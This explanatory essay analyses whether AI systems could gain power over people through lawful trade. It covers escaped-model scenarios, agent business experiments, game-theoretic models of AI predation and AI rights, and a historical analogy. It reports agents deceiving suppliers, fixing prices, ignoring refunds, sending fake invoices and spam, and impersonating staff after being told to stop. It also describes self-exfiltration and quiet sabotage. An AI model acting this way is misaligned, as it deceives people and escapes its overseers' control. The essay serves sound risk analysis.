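The formula's result depends heavily on A, so the AI's starting position matters. The AI might be a copy that has escaped from its developer, a system that directs a large company from within, or one of many agents spread across the economy.

Xu and Shulman's main argument is about an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control. In their scenario, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), or an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Alice uploads a copy of itself to the internet. In the simple version of the story, the copy outcompetes Alpha because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI do what people want. Xu and Shulman find this version weak because Alpha would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times more resources, so the alignment tax would have to be very large for the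 copy to catch up.

They argue that this comparison leaves out most of what Alice has. The hedge fund employee took $100 million, but also knew the fund's trading strategies, which could be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund than 0.01 per cent. Alice similarly carries its own weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work. Alice could sell them to Beta, a competitor of Alpha. Xu and Shulman estimate their value to Beta as follows:

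- A monopoly on the model is worth one to three times the cost of training, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion.
- Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits.
- Beta captures between 10 and 50 per cent of the market.

They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from their assumptions, because 10 per cent of half of $1 trillion is $50 billion. The upper figure seems to leave out the halving, which would reduce the most Beta should pay to $750 billion. Even with $50 billion, Alice would start 20 times poorer than a trillion-dollar rival instead of 10,000 times poorer, and with a relative growth factor of 2 it would catch up in a little over four years.

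Finally, Xu and Shulman expect investors to see AGI coming and spend heavily before it arrives. They quote Paul Christiano's reasoning that if someone could raise money to train an AI able to take over the world, someone else could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on a less powerful one. Investors would therefore bid up chip prices and researchers' pay until training a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. The market for such models would grow to a moderate share of the world's wealth, and Alice's weights would be worth a share of that.

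Ben Pace, another commenter, doubted that a second seller would only halve the profits, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he wasn't sure. He agreed that in theory software prices should fall very low, and said he had looked for data without success.

The price data that now exist favour Pace. The price of having AI process a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of quality fell 97 per cent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar in Hürriyet Daily News. Models that anyone can download lag the best closed ones by only about four months on average. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. So Beta would be buying a lead that might last only a few months, and Alice would have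 to sell quickly or keep improving, which takes a lot of compute.

The best models still earn a premium. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests between AI models, downloadable models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That value includes staff, contracts, customers' trust and the expected success of future models, none of which a thief would get by copying the current weights. Xu and Shulman were right that investors would spend enormous sums in advance, but their estimate of what a single stolen model is worth looks much too high if prices keep falling as they are now.

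Beta would also be buying stolen property. Xu and Shulman mention that Beta might be in a country whose laws or politics kept Alpha's technology out. That could make the sale easier, but it wouldn't make it lawful elsewhere. So an AI that stays within the law mostly can't use this shortcut.

Donald Hobson objected to measuring the contest in resources, because an opponent can steal a company's money or sabotage its systems without first becoming richer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed, and compared Alice to the conquistadors who defeated far larger forces. If they are right, the formula overestimates the time an escaped AI needs. But most of their examples involve theft, sabotage or manipulation, and defences against hacking and deception could act against an AI that used those methods. Kokotajlo also suggested that copies of Alice still working for Alpha could refuse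 to cooperate or quietly undermine Alpha's plans. Quiet undermining would be much harder to catch, because the AI would only be doing its job badly.

### An AI that directs a large company

An AI that already directs a large company does not have to catch up with it, because R and A are the same money, so T is zero. The AI has to be given that position and keep it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to help. They argue that AI will eventually make faster and better decisions about investments and supplies, so companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. AI developers have another reason to delegate, because their models help build the next ones. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this use of AI may improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

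Most of what such an AI would do is lawful. A board may take recommendations from anyone and accept all of them. If the AI gave the board false figures, the company would soon be misleading its shareholders as well. A report is harder to classify as lawful or unlawful if every figure is correct but the AI has left out the option it does not want. Where a few founders hold most of the votes, the AI would have to win over only them, though they might watch the company more closely than thousands of small shareholders would.

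Contracts limit how much of a company's income an AI with influence over it could redirect. At least $417 billion of Anthropic's commitments are due regardless of its sales, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. But the money is committed to chips and servers, which a misaligned AI would probably want to buy anyway, so directors looking for a suspicious change in spending might not find one.

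### Many agents at once

As agents spread across the economy, AI could gain influence without any single system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60 per cent of American output pays for human labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households as wages, and companies would have less reason to serve them. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on their citizens and might listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this could happen without any agents coordinating to gain power, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

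Few of these steps break any law. A company can legally replace its purchasing department with better software, and customers can legally choose the cheaper product. It would be illegal for the agents to fix prices together, or for their owners to use them to deceive customers.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect such a network of agents to form by default and to mix freely with the human economy. They cite early experiments in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so wealth might shift towards whoever has the best models. They also warn about speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents, and nobody needed to plan the collapse.

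The formula can also give a rough idea of the pace, if A is the wealth that AI systems direct and R the wealth that people direct. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems direct 1 per cent of all wealth and that the ratio of A to R grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. A would equal R after about 17 years, or in less than seven if the factor were 2. But owners can hand over decisions much faster than profits accumulate. When a pension fund gives its portfolio to an AI manager, the whole sum moves in a day. So Hoagy's point about other people's money matters even more here than for a single firm.

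*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A funding crisis could interrupt that progress, and The Korea Times reports that investors had grown more sceptical of data-centre spending in the weeks before Anthropic's listing. An interruption would slow the spread of AI into new decisions and give people time to consider which ones they wanted back. Decisions already delegated would be harder to take back, especially in companies that had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

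## Checking what AI systems can earn on their own today

To grow by trade, an AI has to earn more than it costs to run. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave the example of a capable agent that might take $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. That is faster than the tenfold yearly growth that looked so unlikely for the example firm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes his example but also cites tests in which almost all the language models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. Those tests used written problems and models that are now old. Since then several groups have given agents a business to run, and the agents have done far better with simulated customers than with real ones.

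### Simulated vending machines

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the startup Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers. The second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports, so the test largely measures whether a model can work coherently through a very long job.

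In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000, according to Futurism. Opus 4.8 did much worse in May. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July, the best score at the time. That is 18 per cent of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make, though no human player's result underlies that estimate.

Turning $500 into $11,182 is 22-fold growth in a year. At that rate the example firm's $100,000 would become $2.2 million, but an agent that started with $100,000 would not sell many more drinks from one vending machine. The simulation also supplies the customers, whom a real business has to find.

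Andon Labs also runs a contest, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models compete and can email, trade with and pay each other. In the July round GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but it later moved towards similar deals. Over six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, and in one of those runs it reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

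This matters because the lawful route needs an AI that makes money without such tricks. There is some evidence that honesty reduces earnings. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, though it still joined some price cartels. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5, went back towards the old behaviour. But GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over the same six runs and still beat Opus 5. Real customers can also dispute a payment, leave a bad review or sue, so cheating probably pays better in the simulation than it would outside.

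### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. At first the agent lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The agent running a later machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. It went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away its stock.

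Andon Labs then moved on to shops. In San Francisco it signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude. Luna chose the stock and manages the human staff. In April Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) described the store as "reportedly profitable". Later reports contradict this. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* put it "down $62,000" in August, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a reporter who went there in September, reported that $60,000 remained. The August report may have confused the amount lost with the amount left, since a balance of $62,000 in August would fit the September figure. Either way, the shop has lost tens of thousands of dollars.

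Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026. It started with $21,000 and took in $4,659 in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By 12 May sales totalled $5,700 and Mona had spent more than $16,000, some of it on set-up (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still losing money in November, that it logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

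Mona was good at paperwork. It arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas. It was bad at buying food. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and sent ten separate orders to one supplier within 48 hours. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited memory, because Mona forgets old orders once they fall outside the text it can process at once. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name.

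Neither experiment has a comparison shop under a human manager, and many new cafés run by people also lose money. The Stockholm café has poor signage, and one visitor walked past the entrance twice before finding it. So we can't attribute all the losses to the AI, but they show that simulated profits have not carried over to real shops.

### Earning money online

An AI that wanted to grow quickly would probably try to earn money online. Bottleneck Labs tested whether AI can do this in September 2026 by giving seven leading models $300 each and a computer, and telling them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. AI Daily Digest (2026) reports that they had no revenue. Together they spent about $3,200, of which about $2,800 paid for running the models. That comes to about $400 per agent, so each would have needed sales of over $130 a day just to cover the cost of running its model.

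Some of the models turned to crime or something close to it. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers fake invoices for $12,431, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours. The test lasted three days, which is too short to build an honest business, so it favoured quick schemes. The result therefore shows little about what the same models could earn in six months.

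Freelancing avoids part of the problem, because the client already wants the work done. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark, tests agents on whole freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues report that the best agents completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a professional standard. If a client pays $200 for an acceptable job and nothing otherwise, an agent with that success rate earns $5 per attempt on average, and it loses money if an attempt costs more than that. It would also disappoint 39 clients out of 40, and few marketplaces would keep such a seller. The 2.5 per cent figure predates several generations of models and is best read as a starting point.

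Some AI agents already earn money, but very little. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the AI company MiniMax, which reports that one of its models costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of non-stop work. An agent with those earnings and costs would clear $32 a week before paying for servers and failed attempts. Both figures are self-reported and come from different systems, so they only suggest that agents may be able to break even in a few niches.

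Trading needs no clients or stock, and researchers have built many agents for it. But short trading contests reveal very little about skill. If seven models trade at random and each is as likely to gain as to lose, the chance that at least one ends ahead is 1 − (1/2)⁷, or 99 per cent. Someone will always be able to announce a winner. Suppose instead that an agent really is skilled and earns μ a year on average, with yearly swings of σ (the standard deviation). Its expected gain exceeds two standard deviations of luck only after

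T = (2σ/μ)²

years. With an average return of 10 per cent and swings of 40 per cent, which is modest for cryptocurrency, T is 64 years. An agent that trades thousands of times a day on small, independent price differences could prove itself much sooner, because its swings would be smaller compared with its returns.

### Reading a claim of profit

Sales are the easiest figure to publish and the least useful. Qu and colleagues' break-even test subtracts the agent's own running costs, but a fuller account would be:

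net profit = sales − stock, rent and wages − cost of running the AI − value of unpaid human help

The San Francisco shop's balance fell by about $40,000 in the five months after it opened. Five months' rent is $37,500, which leaves only $2,500 and the shop's revenue to cover wages, stock and the AI itself. But according to the September report, revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. Andon Labs therefore probably pays some of the bills from other funds, in which case the true loss is larger than the fall in the balance.

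Human help is harder to count. A clerk at the store told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store." In Stockholm, Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, and it describes the café as a controlled experiment, not a commercial venture. Mona's costs would go up if it had to handle employment law, insurance and its own technical maintenance, or pay someone else to. An AI that escaped from its developer would have no sponsor to cover these things.

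Novelty can also inflate early sales beyond what later AI-run cafés are likely to get. One customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it for three months. If both deals are included in the first fortnight's takings, they made up more than a quarter of the total.

The number of attempts behind a result also matters. Vending-Bench reduces the effect of luck by averaging five runs per model, but each shop is a single case. A developer who launches 50 agents and publicises the one that made money has not shown that the next one will. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today September 8 2026* (2026) advises anyone whose supplier promises an agent that grows revenue by itself to ask for a public result on the Bottleneck Labs test. This request is reasonable, though a longer test would be fairer.

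### An economy without economic instructions

Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs told their agents to make money. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested whether economic behaviour would appear without that instruction. The study placed six identical agents in a closed world for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 each time it called its language model, and dropped out at zero. The only source of new energy was three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program awarded energy only for correct answers. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. The standard prompt told them to survive but suggested no strategy for trading, lending or cooperating.

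Zhang and Shang ran 24 of these worlds with GPT and DeepSeek models, and one more without any puzzles. In the world without puzzles, the agents talked and chose leaders but never gave each other energy. In the other worlds, they made loans, promised puzzles in return for votes, and rescued agents that were about to run out of energy. In the 12 main worlds, 34 of the 86 transfers went to an agent that did not have enough energy for its next daily charge, and 32 of those 34 were large enough to cover it.

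| Version of the world | Worlds | Transfers | Successful rescues | Loans | Promises of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader assigns the puzzles | 6 | 52 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Elected leader has only a title | 6 | 34 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Neutral words replace political ones | 4 | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Energy has no effect | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

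Giving the leader real power made the worlds more unequal. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for puzzles and one for energy, where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean one agent has almost everything. The average was 0.085 higher when leaders assigned the puzzles, often to themselves. But puzzles went unassigned on fewer days, and agents went for shorter periods without work. The evidence is thin, with only 12 worlds and a p-value of 0.025 that just meets the threshold Zhang and Shang had set. The effect was more than twice as large for GPT as for DeepSeek.

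When energy had no effect, no agent could drop out, and gifts and loans almost disappeared. The agents still held 89 contested elections and traded votes for puzzles. This gives some support to the instrumental convergence argument, since agents competed for control over scarce work even when their survival did not depend on it. However, language models are trained on a great deal of text about human politics, and the agents may have been imitating it. Replacing the political words with neutral symbols did not stop the competition, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a model can recognise an election without the political words.

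The agents were not self-sufficient, however. In the 12 main worlds they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, but their 18,349 model calls alone cost about 1,470. An agent lasted 11 days on average, while one that did nothing would have lasted 12. Zhang and Shang chose the prices, so these results mainly reflect how scarce they made energy.

The experiment cannot show whether agents could earn a living among people. The agents could earn money only by solving puzzles, and they had no outside customers or competitors with better products. There were no disputes over payment because a program checked every answer and paid at once. Zhang and Shang's results are more useful for predicting how agents might treat each other once they have money than for judging whether they will get any.

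### The technical gaps

Qu and colleagues identify four obstacles to building agents that support themselves. Agents do well on separate tasks but struggle with whole jobs that involve coordination and repeated revision, as the Remote Labor Index showed. Benchmarks rarely measure income and running costs together, so an agent can look successful while losing money. Small mistakes build up over long jobs because an agent relies on its own earlier output. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or strategies often break something that used to work.

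Agents must be able to repair most of their errors, so the third obstacle is less serious than it sounds. An agent that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 steps without an error, yet the best models make a profit in Vending-Bench runs at least that long. An agent that forgets to order crisps can order them later. It cannot so easily recover from losing a wallet key or signing a contract that commits it to years of rent, so its prospects depend on how often it makes mistakes of that kind.

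Qu and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will remove these obstacles. They also argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at business in general, because a profit in one narrow trade, or for part of the year, would keep it going. That is plausible for survival, but growth is harder because a small niche soon fills up.

### How far current systems get

AI agents can already do most of what it takes to set up a business. Mona handled the permits and the hiring, Automaton's code can pay for servers, and Manfred reportedly opened a bank account. Agents can also sell things to real people. But neither shop has made a profit, nor did any of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents. Without a profit, agents have nothing to spend on extra compute, and so far they depend on people much more than people depend on them. Researchers also test whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers,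 which affects how easily people could shut one down but not whether it can cover its costs.

Progress in the simulation has been quick but uneven. The best Vending-Bench score cited for July was about 40 per cent higher than the one for February. If that pace continued, models would match the estimated score for the human strategy around the autumn of 2028. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, though, and between those months Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessors. Developers have also released stronger models since July.

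The cost of running AI agents is falling faster than their skill is rising. Another 97 per cent fall in the price of AI output, like the one since the end of 2024, would cut the cost of each agent in the Bottleneck Labs test from $400 to about $12. An online-only business would benefit most because it has few other expenses, while a café would still owe rent and wages. But an agent with no customers would still lose money, however little it cost to run.

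An AI wouldn't have to win its first sale if somebody gave it a business that already had customers. It could do a mediocre job for years while those customers kept paying. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent that takes over an existing organisation and has access to its email, phone and bank account. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list.

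## Deciding whether lawful accumulation would amount to a takeover

A future agent might get past these problems, perhaps because somebody gives it a working business, and become as rich as the largest companies. That would not yet be a takeover, because people might still be able to undo it. Governments have taxed very rich companies, broken them up and sometimes nationalised them. People disagree about whether governments could still do this to an AI, and whether it would matter if they couldn't.

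### Why a rich AI might not revolt

An AI may do what someone wants because it shares their values or because they pay it. Optimists about AI think payment could be enough. An AI that cared only about paperclips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips. Developers would then not have to give it human values, which is much harder.

Such an AI would have little reason to revolt. A revolt could fail, and someone could discover the plan early, especially if it needed many allies. War also destroys things that both sides want. A very capable AI could earn a lot of money, so working might get it as many paperclips as fighting would.

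People start out owning nearly all the world's capital, and they could live on the returns and on state benefits even if nobody hired them. Optimists expect AI systems to respect this property much as young people respect the property of the old, who couldn't defend it by force either. In the optimists' view, AI systems would have learned human customs and would need stable laws to plan ahead. Each system would also eventually become obsolete, so none would want to set a precedent for robbing the weak.

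The comparison with old people is the weakest part of this argument. Old people vote, and the young are often their children. An ageing AI might be able to pass its assets to its successor, or support rules that protect old AI systems but not people. Owners can also lose property lawfully, as when governments tax inherited estates or let inflation reduce the value of pensions. A retired humanity would be safe only while it had some say over such decisions, and the argument gives little reason to expect that it would. The argument gives a decent reason to think a rich AI might not kill anyone, but people who live comfortably and can never change the rules are close to the pets in Buterin's warning.

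### What an unstoppable AI would leave people

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that is far more capable than any human, gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing leaves the AI best off if people do nothing and worst off if they punish the theft. People will punish it only if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft itself. In that case, the AI expects to be punished, so it buys the zinc.

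Thompson then weakens people's position step by step:

- The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI. It "skims", taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay.
- People cannot leave either. The AI taxes them, leaving enough that they keep mining.
- The AI has only one chance to take anything. People mine just enough for themselves, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance.

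In the skimming and taxing cases, the AI holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets now by taking everything, and s is what it gets in each later period afterwards. T is what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. δ measures its patience, from 0 (only the present counts) to 1 (the future counts equally). If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ has to be at least 60/90, or 0.67, for the AI to do at least as well by taking a moderate share. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that full predation happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient, all at the same time.

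This relies on people producing something the AI cannot easily replace. If machines could mine the zinc after the people were gone, s might be 50 instead of 10. Then δ would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible, so even a perfectly patient AI would take everything. Thompson replies that human work could stay useful because the AI would have better things to do than mine zinc. If an AI needed nothing from people, he suggests they could bribe it to do less harm, but it is unclear what they could offer. An AI could also be impatient despite its long potential life, for example if it expected a rival to replace it.

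Even if Thompson is right, most of his outcomes are takeovers. When the AI skims or taxes, it doesn't trade, and people cannot stop it. He says the same logic applies to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if that raised output. Under his model, an AI might have reasons to keep people alive and productive, but people would still have lost control.

The lawful route starts in Thompson's first case, where people can still punish the AI. He treats the cost of punishment as fixed, but an AI could raise it through lawful trade until it is too costly to punish. Suppose an AI abuses its position and does $10 billion of harm. If it only sells invoicing software, cutting it off might cost $1 billion, so the threat is credible. If it runs the payment system, cutting it off might cost $1 trillion, and people would probably put up with the abuse.

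### Legal rights as a way to avoid a fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. This would let an AI lawfully accumulate wealth for itself, and they think it would also make people safer.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A developer that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain or delete it. The AI has reason to resist, and both sides do better by striking first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each either leave the other side alone or attack it, meaning they try to disable it permanently.

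| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. So humans do better by attacking in either case, and so do the AIs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

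The threat of legal punishment would do little to deter the AI, because the AI already expects to be switched off. A treaty not to fight wouldn't help either, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach.

Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce, and the two sides can make them repeatedly. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a gain of 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack, so both have a reason not to attack.

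The result holds only if the value of successive trades falls very slowly. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, no number of trades brings the total above 3,000. Thousands of small trades a day would easily meet the condition, but a few large bargains a year would not.

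Trust matters too. Once trade is possible, peace is stable but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and argue that granting rights early would signal that humans intend to cooperate. Their payoffs can be used to work out how much trust is needed. Let V be the value of long-run trade to each side and p the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace is the better bet if

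p > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

Each side must be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the other if V is 5,001, but only about 17 per cent sure if V is 10,000. So trade has to be worth far more than conquest to reliably prevent a fight.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that trade can reduce conflict, but the groups had similar abilities, which may not be true of people and advanced AI.

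The case for AI rights depends heavily on the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with "moderate-power" AI, which people cannot reliably control but which could not easily defeat people. Weaker AI poses little danger with or without rights, and rights would not restrain an AI that could win very easily.

They illustrate the moderate case with a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 72 per cent from war and humans only 8 per cent. Peace is still better for both, but the AI could demand up to 92 per cent of everything. Trade can keep the peace while the terms get steadily worse for people, and an AI can use the wealth it accumulates to improve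 its chances of winning a war.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and propose duties to go with the rights. An AI should not improve its own capabilities without human oversight, and should not buy weapons or political influence. Penalties should depend on how much a breach helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, because the breach may not have caused any damage yet. They also want people to invest in defensive technology, such as a shutdown system that works some of the time, or a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. This would help deter an attack but would not slow the AI's accumulation.

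They also consider whether AI rights would be impossible to withdraw. They argue that people would probably want to withdraw them only after an AI had done something frightening, and that the public would then unite. But lawful accumulation might never produce a frightening event, and a voter who depended on an AI for a job and a pension might see no reason to act.

The claim that rights would not make conflict more likely also assumes that conflict is practically certain without them. If developers could keep AI systems under control for a few decades, granting them rights would bring forward a danger that people might otherwise have had time to reduce.

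### When nobody needs human work

Thompson and Salib and Goldstein all rely on human work staying useful. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could end this need. The danger to wages and consumer spending is only part of their argument. They also expect people to lose three checks on the state:

- Tax: a government funded by AI profits might resemble one that lives on oil money, often called a rentier state, which has less need to keep its people productive and reasonably content.
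- Force: rulers have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. Automated police and weapons might not refuse.
- Law: AI could write and apply rules too complicated for people to follow. Courts might stay open, but people would struggle to use them to defend their interests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their own needs. Relative disempowerment might provoke little resistance because most people would feel better off, and by the time it became absolute they might have no means to resist.

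Culture could change too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes assessing the argument, calls it a great point that cultures have had to keep people productive. In the past, a way of life that left everyone unable to work could not last, but it could if AI did the work.

One objection is that people do not need wages if they own shares and the state taxes AI. Everyone could live on the growth of an index fund, which buys a small part of every listed company. But an index fund would not include AI-run firms that never sold shares to the public, and a state that no longer needed its people might not share the tax revenue with them. Both solutions depend on people keeping political influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

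Another objection is that people will have AI advisers. A president or company director could ask whether current policies were putting humans at risk, and an honest adviser would explain how to avoid that risk. This is a good reply to the idea that people would lose power without noticing. It is weaker where competition pushes companies to automate regardless of what their directors think, and it fails if the advisers are misaligned.

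Others expect institutions to correct one another, since the state can regulate the economy and culture can influence the state. The essay *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* accepts that each of these checks is reasonable on its own, but points out that the economy, the state and culture would all be relying less on people at the same time. Using one to fix another would put more strain on a system that was also weakening.

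The comparison with oil states gives mixed evidence. Many are autocracies, but Norway grew rich from oil and stayed democratic. It already had strong elections, courts and tax collection when companies found large amounts of oil in the North Sea in the late 1960s. So people may be able to keep control if the institutions are in place before the new money arrives.

### The East India companies

The English East India Company is the best-known case of a trading company that became a government. It received a royal charter in 1600 and traded in India for more than a century with the permission of Mughal emperors and local rulers. In 1717 an emperor let it trade in Bengal free of customs duties for a small yearly payment. Its employees used the exemption for their private trade, which cost the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, a good deal of revenue.

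In 1757 the Company defeated the nawab at Plassey after plotting with one of his commanders and with Bengal's leading bankers. After the Company won another victory, the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces in 1765. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory. By the 1820s the Company had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

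Trade gave the Company local allies, money and legal privileges, but the Company needed a battle to turn these into rule. It also had warships, forts and a supportive government at home. The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter let it keep soldiers and build forts, and in 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade, killing or driving out most of the inhabitants. So neither company shows that trade can become rule without force. An AI that followed the same path would at some point have to plot or fight, and defences could be used against it then.

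The strength of the state also mattered. When the English company fought the Mughal empire in the 1680s, it lost and paid a large fine. By 1757 the empire had largely broken up, and Bengal was much easier to defeat. Most modern states are far stronger than eighteenth-century Bengal, though Kulveit and colleagues worry that states could become weaker or less interested in protecting their people.

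In other ways, the comparison understates the risk. The Company depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and mass refusal to cooperate later helped end British rule. An AI with enough robots might not depend on people in this way. The Company also answered to Parliament, which began regulating it closely in 1773 and replaced its rule with that of the Crown in 1858. An AI that dominated every country would answer to no such authority. Even with these advantages, Indians did not regain control until 1947, 190 years after Plassey.

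### What would make accumulation irreversible

Three things could stop people from undoing lawful accumulation: dependence on the AI, its capture of rule-making, and its control of force.

People depend on an AI to a dangerous degree if stopping it would hurt them more than they are willing to bear. A useful test is to compare how long they could manage without it with how long replacing it would take. If hospitals could cope for two weeks without an AI that runs their supplies, and a substitute would take two years, a threat to shut it down is not credible. But people can often end their dependence if they accept some losses. European countries steeply cut their purchases of Russian gas within two years of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, at great expense. They could do so because other suppliers existed and their governments were free to switch.

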